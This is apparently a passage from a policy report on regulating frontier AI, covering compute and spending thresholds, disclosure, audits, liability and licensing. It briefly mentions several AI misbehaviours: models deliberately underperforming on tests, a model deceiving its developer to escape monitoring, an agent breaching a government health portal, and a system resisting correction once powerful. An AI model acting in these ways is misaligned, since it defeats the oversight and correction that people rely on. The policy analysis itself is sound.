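Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise harder cases. A run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, so the developer repeats some of the work. A model may go on learning after release, which blurs the boundary between training and use. A company may use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a successor that stays below the threshold. Legislators can settle each question, but states may settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to arrange their accounts to suit the rules.

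### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less compute. Suppose that the amount they need falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a capability that once took C operations takes C/rᵗ. The saving reaches tenfold when rᵗ = 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln r.

| Yearly saving (r) | Years until a tenfold saving | FLOP needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ |
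|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

The lowest rate in the table is close to an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI and colleagues. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. A tenfold saving could therefore take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. They measured how accurately models predict text, which leaves out much of what later training adds. The two higher rates are assumptions that allow for faster progress, and the current rate is uncertain. Heim and Koessler found only a few studies and no agreement on how to measure performance.

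Even at the lowest rate, if a legislature set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and left it unchanged for two years, the threshold would miss new models as capable as those it was originally meant to cover. It would also cover more and more models. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and only a handful were known or thought to exceed 10²⁵. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

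Cheaper chips contribute to this growth. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run would fall from $70 million to $7 million in about seven years. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover smaller companies that train ordinary models with a lot of compute and still miss capable models trained with slightly less.

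How regulators should update the threshold depends on its purpose. If it marks a level of danger, it should fall as methods improve, though not necessarily as fast, because society may also get better at defending itself. If it marks the frontier, where nobody yet knows what models can do, it should rise as developers train larger models and learn that older ones are safe. Raising it also keeps the number of covered companies manageable, but the regulator then accepts more risk from models that are no longer covered.

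The AI Act leaves it to the European Commission to update the compute threshold. The law could instead specify how the threshold adjusts. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a formula that lowers it as new models do better on standard tests. Heim and Koessler mention keeping it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model, so if the largest run took 10²⁷ FLOP, the rules would start at 10²⁶. This would track the frontier automatically, but a model could stop being covered merely because a rival had trained a bigger one. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret.

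### Capable models that need little training compute

A model can also gain ability after training by doing more work on each question. This became clear in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Later that month, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computing that cost over $100 million. Experts disagree about whether the bill would have covered o1. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly would not have covered the smaller o1-mini, although o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics.

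*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing power at the time of use could make a model below the computing threshold as capable as those above it. But a model of GPT-4's level could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computing power without substantial further research. Counting the extra computing towards the threshold would also create a problem, because whether the rules covered a model would then depend on how somebody used it.

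Distillation is another way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires many of the same abilities with much less compute. The developer of the small model avoids most of the cost of discovery and, if the law counts only its own training run, may avoid the rules as well. New York's legislature tried to prevent this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered distilled copies of frontier models if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million. Such a clause works only if the regulator can learn where a model's training data came from. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with further training, takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of that used in the initial run according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

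OpenAI's flagship models provide the clearest evidence that a more capable model can take less compute to train. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 took less than its predecessor because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training run alone to continue the pattern. These are outside estimates, since OpenAI did not publish the totals. Some of Anderljung's co-authors preferred a law that applied only to models trained with more compute than any already on the market. If the estimates are right, such a law would have missed GPT-5.

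Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, and its figure covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more computing to develop once experiments are included. A regulator tracking that spending would have seen growth even though the final run used less computing.

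### Whether a crude filter is good enough

Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is in the right place. Known harms such as toxic output and leaks of private data occur in models far below either threshold. Small models also often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion.

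That last comparison overstates the problem, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The formula gives roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. Falcon therefore has 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Llama was also the newer model, so the example is better evidence that a compute threshold becomes outdated quickly than that compute fails to separate strong models from weak ones at any given time.

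Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They would use compute only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get the regulator's attention and have to undergo tests, and the results would decide which precautions the developer must keep. A crude trigger is more acceptable when the duty it imposes is less burdensome, so on this view a threshold is a reasonable basis for requiring a company to notify the government but not for banning its product.

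Testing can exempt harmless models above the threshold, but it does not help with dangerous models below it, because nobody will test them. Heim and Koessler thought that improvements made after initial training would rarely let a model overtake rivals trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They cited estimates that such improvements were equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. That margin looks thin now that reasoning models have arrived. A lower threshold would help, but it would also cover the smaller companies that it should spare.

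Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several risk measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, which draws on her essay, also recommends moving thresholds and clearer rules for counting operations. Cohere had a stake in the outcome because it develops AI models, and Hooker led its research laboratory. A percentile threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would cover the same share of models in a year when none were dangerous as in a year when most were. The index would require testing a model before deciding whether the rules apply to it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that alternatives to compute thresholds would hurt start-ups, which would have to pay to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

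### Tested capability

A law could cover any model that can, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. This would tie the rule more closely to the harm, and the rule would apply however the developer had trained the model. It would also treat an efficient small model and a wasteful large one the same if they could do the same things.

Tests of a model's abilities can begin only once there is something to test, which is too late to decide who has duties about how to train the model or protect it from theft during training. Small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably, and failure to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent. Developers can choose the tests that suit them, or train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the ability. Models may also underperform deliberately, which becomes harder to detect as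 they get better at recognising tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. The public currently depends on large developers for much of what it knows about their models, so a capability trigger could reduce the information available to regulators. The law can avoid this by using another trigger to decide which developers must run the tests, then using the results to set how strict their duties are.

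Anderljung and colleagues consider a variant that exempts any model its developer expects to be weaker than the strongest model already shown to be safe. The threshold would rise as stronger models were shown to be safe, and regulators would not have to define danger in the abstract. But a new model may use less compute than the safe one and still surpass it because of better data or a new algorithm. The regulator would need sensitive technical details to judge which differences matter.

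### The developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering companies instead of models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose a different amount or count only spending on computing.

They liken regulating frontier AI to supervising banks rather than approving drugs. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as institutions because a failure anywhere in a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Similarly, an AI developer may let a spy steal a dangerous algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and neither failure would show up in the properties of a particular model.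 A developer may also run together hundreds of small models that each fall below a compute threshold, or combine an agent that lacks knowledge of weapons with a weaker model that has it.

The regulator's job would also be easier. Accountants already measure spending, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States. A company could plan for its duties a year ahead, and it would gain little by shrinking a model to stay under a threshold.

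The main weakness of a spending threshold is that, if it is high enough to spare start-ups, it will miss one that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars. A large company could also divide its work among affiliates. Four firms under one owner that each spent $300 million would all fall below the threshold despite spending $1.2 billion between them, so the law has to combine their spending. Covered research is also hard to define. The sample text refers to models that can reason across many domains at roughly the level of human thought, but Goertzel and Pitt could not find a clear boundary for such research. This matters less here, because a company that spends billions on language models could hardly claim to be doing something else.

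Some laws use the company's revenue instead. Revenue is easier to check than research spending but less closely tied to the danger, because a well-funded start-up can train a frontier model before it has sold anything.

### The use

In an early policy paper from 2022, the UK government proposed to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Existing regulators would apply common principles in their own fields, so a financial regulator would oversee AI in banks. This approach covers cheap, narrow systems that would fall below any compute threshold. It also suits harms that depend on context, since a model that is harmless in a game may discriminate when used for hiring. Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate domestic applications but much harder to regulate frontier development, partly because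 compliance is so difficult to verify.

Rules on how AI is used address frontier risks late, if at all. During training, a model may acquire a tendency to deceive that its customers can neither detect nor correct. Criminals will not declare their uses, and lawful users can avoid the rules by describing a system as an adviser when it makes the decision. Ritchie and colleagues report that the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 strengthened doubts about the British approach. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate frontier development as well, but had not done so when they wrote.

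Rules about uses are not necessarily lighter, either. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users, except small ones, whenever AI could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Clearer drafting could exclude that case, but a law about uses will always involve far more people than one about a handful of developers.

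### How current laws combine the triggers

The AI Act combines all four to some degree. It bans certain uses and attaches special duties to others, such as screening job applicants. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line after considering its abilities, its training data and its reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. This allows the Commission to cover some of the models that a compute threshold misses, if it learns about them in time.

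American laws depend more on compute and company size. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* notes that three states had passed frontier safety laws by 2026. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later training towards the total. Its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law.

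Requiring both high compute and high revenue protects small companies, but a developer can escape the heavier duties by falling short on either. A law that applied to developers who met either threshold would be harder to avoid. It would cover a high-revenue company whose newest model took little compute and a start-up whose first model took a great deal, so regulators would have a few more firms to supervise. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also allows for alternative criteria, though the criteria it would combine are measures of spending.

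The choice of trigger also determines whether the rules cover models that a company uses only internally. Such a model has no customers to count and no release date, so rules that start with a sale or a public launch do not apply while it stays inside the company. The 2023 executive order avoided this problem by covering planned and ongoing training. California's law avoids it only in part. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of using their own models internally and send summaries of their assessments to the state, but they have to publish reports about individual models only when they offer those models to others. New York's law takes a similar approach. It is less certain whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act mainly governs models that companies place on the EU market, but its preamble indicates that models with systemic risk should always be subject to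 the relevant duties. A developer that kept its best model in an American data centre and sold only weaker ones in Europe would have a strong argument that the Act did not apply to its best model. A trigger based on the company's spending would remove that argument only if the resulting duties covered everything the company built.

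## Requiring disclosure, audits and liability

The mildest rules leave developers free to build and sell what they like, but require them to disclose what they are doing, let outsiders check their work, or pay for any harm it causes. These duties suit a regulator who cannot yet tell which models are dangerous, since an unnecessary report burdens developers much less than an unnecessary ban. But they protect the public only indirectly, because somebody has to act on the report and the developer has to be able to pay.

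### Published safety plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects its weights from theft and decides whether to use a model internally. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

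Officials can enforce this law by comparing what a company did with what it wrote in its plan, without having to decide how safe a model should be. However, the threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to write vague plans that promise little, since these are easier to follow. Publishing the plans partly offsets this, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare different developers' plans.

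New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois's SB 315 is closely related to both laws and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

The EU's AI Act requires more of the regulator. All developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and inform the companies that build on their models. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can therefore object that a plan is inadequate, even if the developer followed it.

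The Act states these duties in a few lines, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Developers that sign its safety chapter decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before selling it in Europe. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Most of the detailed reports go to officials rather than to the public.

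### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Officials learn from incident reports about failures that a plan did not prevent. California allows 15 days for most reports and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, while New York allows 72 hours. The deadlines in the EU's Code range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights, or a loss of control, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody and probably would not have qualified.

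The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control. It doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that an agent it could switch off had never escaped its control. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe it has occurred, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time than a careful one. OpenAI took about two months to learn of the Medicare breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay.

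Under a broader definition, a small office would struggle to find the serious incidents among the reports it received. Developers and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, and the office could receive a report on each.

Employees may know that a report is false or that the company never filed one. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but the protection covers only those who work on the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on general employment law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

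The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers, although the draft it was based on had one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This is a significant omission because the other duties depend on honest reports from the company. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but an employee who used that channel would get no new protection from dismissal.

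### Independent audits

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own plan, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the plan is good enough. Compliance is easier to audit because the plan supplies the standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested borrowing from established standards bodies.

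The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of review, and the largest developers would have the most duties. It counts spending and revenue over the previous 36 months and includes affiliates:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Public reports on new models; incident reports |
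| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework; annual compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier |

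Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made models below 10²⁶ operations dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would have access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the corrections were sufficient. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, first for up to 45 days under a provisional order and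 then for renewable periods of 90 days.

The verifier would mainly have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes a simple comparison. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 3%. The bill also does not specify how to weigh benefits to customers against deaths among people who never used the product.

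Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier had caused it through wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would accept the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, the main penalty for careless work would be losing a licence. The bill does not give developers the same immunity.

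### Private regulators and the problem of who pays

The bill's verifiers resemble a scheme that Clark and Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), when Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked at OpenAI. Clark and Hadfield argue that governments are too slow and too poorly funded to write good technical rules for AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total.

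Under their scheme, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every covered company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The government supervises the regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. This differs from self-regulation because the industry does not choose the goal.

One objection is that companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. Clark and Hadfield treat that case and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings, and private certification of medical devices as a more hopeful precedent. They answer that the government would punish regulators that failed to deliver the required results.

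That answer works better for common accidents than for rare disasters. Suppose each company has a 0.1% chance of a disaster per year under a strict regulator and a 1% chance under a lax one. If each regulator supervises five companies for five years, the chance of no disaster is 98% (0.999²⁵) for the strict regulator and 78% (0.99²⁵) for the lax one. The government would usually see two clean records and could not tell which regulator was doing its job. It would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to replace.

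California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would encourage developers to volunteer for certification, but it would also give them more reason to choose a lenient certifier. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. That makes its advocacy more credible, but the question of who should pay the certifiers remains open.

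The FRONTIER Act bars a developer and its compliance auditor from having financial interests in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. It leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the Commerce Department. Developers would still choose and pay both auditors and verifiers, which gives those firms a reason to be lenient if they hope to keep a client. A government could avoid this by assigning the verifiers itself and paying them from a levy on developers. That would reduce the competition that regulatory markets depend on, but the trade-off seems reasonable when failures are too rare to expose a bad verifier.

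The White House has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026) describes it as an agreement to "self-police", and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". No court can enforce it, so if a signatory dismissed its auditor after a critical report, the government could not make it hire another. The accord's advantage is speed, since Illinois will not require audits until 2028. It may also help auditors gain experience before the law depends on them.

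### Whether federal law should override state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Roman Yampolskiy, co-author of the 2014 survey of responses to AGI, called it a "positive step" (L.A. Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). The advocacy group ARI considered it an improvement on the prior proposal but wanted "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The clause on state law was the most contentious part.

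That clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, or incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, regulate those who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act, and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

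Lawyers call this preemption. An earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen for three years state rules on how developers build models. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, warning that technology companies would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative" because it overrode so much state law. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no time limit, so states would lose their powers in those areas until Congress changed the law.

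The best argument for a single rule is that frontier developers sell the same models in every state and a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Fifty definitions of an incident would produce a lot of paperwork and perhaps little extra safety. Schruers added at the December debate that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from states where compliance is difficult. That concern is reasonable for AI rules in general, but it has little bearing on this bill because the bill's thresholds exclude almost all small businesses.

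Opponents reply that Congress has been slower to act than the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who spoke in the same debate, accepts federal responsibility for catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes broad preemption. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the June draft's freeze. In February, the White House helped defeat Fiefia's own bill on safety plans and whistleblowers, which gives states some reason to doubt that federal officials would replace the state protections they removed.

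California could also lose its rules on safety plans up to a year before federal ones replaced them. The bill's clause on state law has no delayed start date, but developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The largest developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first available one. The duty to publish reports on new models would apply at once. One of the bill's supporters, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

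On 19 November, Trahan announced a rewrite that would turn the clause into "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would set a minimum and states could enforce stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she published a summary but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to that report, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

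A federal floor would protect state experiments, but companies would still face different rules in different states. Courts would also have to decide what counts as stricter. A state might define incidents much more broadly than federal law does, but allow 15 days to report them instead of three. The rewrite will need either to let courts compare laws one duty at a time or to name an official to make the comparison.

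The dispute was unresolved in early December, and Congress had not passed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress convenes in January, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects for a floor, but Trump could veto it. At the December debate, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and the privacy advocate Alan Butler did not expect it to.

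### What compliance costs

The largest figure in the preemption debate comes from CCIA, whose members include large technology companies. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the total rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that Wagener attributes to faster AI adoption. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth, and it doesn't measure what a frontier developer spends to publish a safety plan or pay an auditor.

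Estimates for the EU's AI Act vary just as widely. In 2021, the European Commission put the cost of compliance for a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, at about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking it. The same year, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with technology-industry funding, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at CEPS, an institute that had helped prepare the Commission's figures, objected that the think tank had applied a worst-case cost far too widely. All these figures concern the Act's rules on high-risk uses, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of frontier developers' duties.

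Suppose, purely for illustration, that the FRONTIER Act's duties cost a company $20 million a year. A developer that just qualified as very large would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so compliance would add 0.6%. For one that just qualified as large, spending about $333 million a year, the same cost would add 6%, though its real share would probably be lower because it would not need the continuing assessment. Costs on this scale are unlikely to determine who builds the best model. A duty that delayed a release by several months could matter much more, but disclosure rules seldom cause such delays.

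The public also pays for supervision. The June draft would have given the Commerce Department's AI centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Liability and insurance

Liability requires less foresight from officials. The developer chooses its precautions and pays for the harm it causes, so it has a reason to use what it knows about its system. A court must decide afterwards who caused the harm and, under most rules, whether the developer was careless.

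The difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would do harm H. The public benefits from the precaution if

c < Δp × H.

A developer with assets A can lose no more than A, so the precaution saves it money only if

c < Δp × min(H, A).

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution that halves this chance prevents an average of $500 million in harm (0.0005 × $1 trillion). But the developer can't lose more than its assets, so the precaution saves it an average of only $10 million (0.0005 × $20 billion). If the precaution costs $100 million, its benefit to the public exceeds its cost, but the developer has no financial reason to take it. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes. The problem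 is worst for the largest disasters, and damages are useless if nobody survives to sue or be sued.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts solve this problem by awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe it risked while it still had the money. Suppose that near misses are 100 times as likely as the $1 trillion disaster and that the same precaution halves the chance of both. If each near miss costs the developer $1 trillion ÷ 100, or $10 billion, the precaution lowers the chance of paying from 10% to 5% and saves an average of $500 million, which gives the developer a good reason to spend $100 million on it.

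This works only if smaller accidents with similar causes usually come before disasters. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction might cause no near misses. Courts would also have to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe, and their estimate could change the award by billions of dollars. In the United States, the Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the near miss above had caused $100 million in harm, the award would be 100 times the compensation.

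Weil would also make developers buy insurance. This would increase the money available to victims, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. No private insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss. The United States requires nuclear operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but it also caps what they owe, so the public bears the risk of the worst accidents. Compulsory insurance for AI would probably need a similar cap, which would leave the public with some of the same risk. Insurance would still be worthwhile for accidents that insurers can cover, such as large cyberattacks.

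Legislators have started to write liability rules for AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. In the EU, a revised directive will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system will have to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was negligent.

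In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed that a public agency certify AI systems it found safe, and that liability depend on certification. The makers and sellers of a certified system would be liable only for negligence, while those responsible for an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm it caused even if they had been careful. Certification would be voluntary, so companies could still sell systems without it.

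Scherer's scheme is attractive for ordinary products because it lets an innovator go ahead without waiting for officials. It has two weaknesses for frontier models. The agency must judge safety in advance, which is the hardest part of licensing, and strict liability does little to deter a company that could never pay for a disaster it caused. The developers taking the largest risks would therefore gain least from a certificate.

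### Paying for safety research

John McGinnis argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that governments should fund research into safe AI instead of restricting AI research. He thought a ban would be almost impossible to enforce worldwide, since software research is easy to hide and its results have both civilian and military uses. Countries that obeyed a ban would fall behind those that ignored it. Public grants could help safe systems arrive first, without requiring officials to decide which research to forbid.

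Unlike the other instruments, funding can make precautions cheaper. If public research cut the cost of the precaution in the earlier example from $100 million to $5 million, the developer would adopt it to save $10 million, without a court or inspector having to intervene. Published research also benefits developers in countries where no regulator can compel them to act.

However, a grant binds only its recipient. Other developers can ignore the resulting technique if it makes a model slower or less useful, and they may use other findings to build stronger models without making them safer. McGinnis's case against bans is weaker against disclosure and audits. A country can require reports from companies with huge data centres and billions in revenue without policing every researcher who writes software, and those companies can comply without stopping their work. If officials want developers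 to use a safety technique they funded, even at a loss, they will still need the power to require it.

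## Requiring permission: licences, pauses and bans

A government can also forbid developers to proceed until they pass a review and receive a licence. It can pause a class of work until a set date or event, or ban it with no planned end. All three measures shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, development would continue unless the secretary of commerce found an imminent catastrophic risk, so weak evidence would favour the developer. Under a licensing law, the developer must produce the evidence and wait if it is weak.

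### Reviewing research in advance

Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two early proposals. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested that scientists in dangerous fields should have to submit their projects to a federal board, which would forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Yampolskiy favoured boards modelled on those that approve university experiments on people. These boards would evaluate research that might lead to AGI and could supervise it, limit its funding or ban some or all of it. They would also encourage work on safety.

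University boards have an easier job because a medical researcher can say in advance what will happen to each volunteer, and volunteers can refuse. Developers of a frontier model learn much of what it can do only after training, and the people it might harm cannot opt out. Posner's test would also miss research that could lead to a cyberattack that killed thousands, because such an attack would not threaten human survival. Both schemes require someone to identify dangerous AI research, but nobody has written a workable definition of it.

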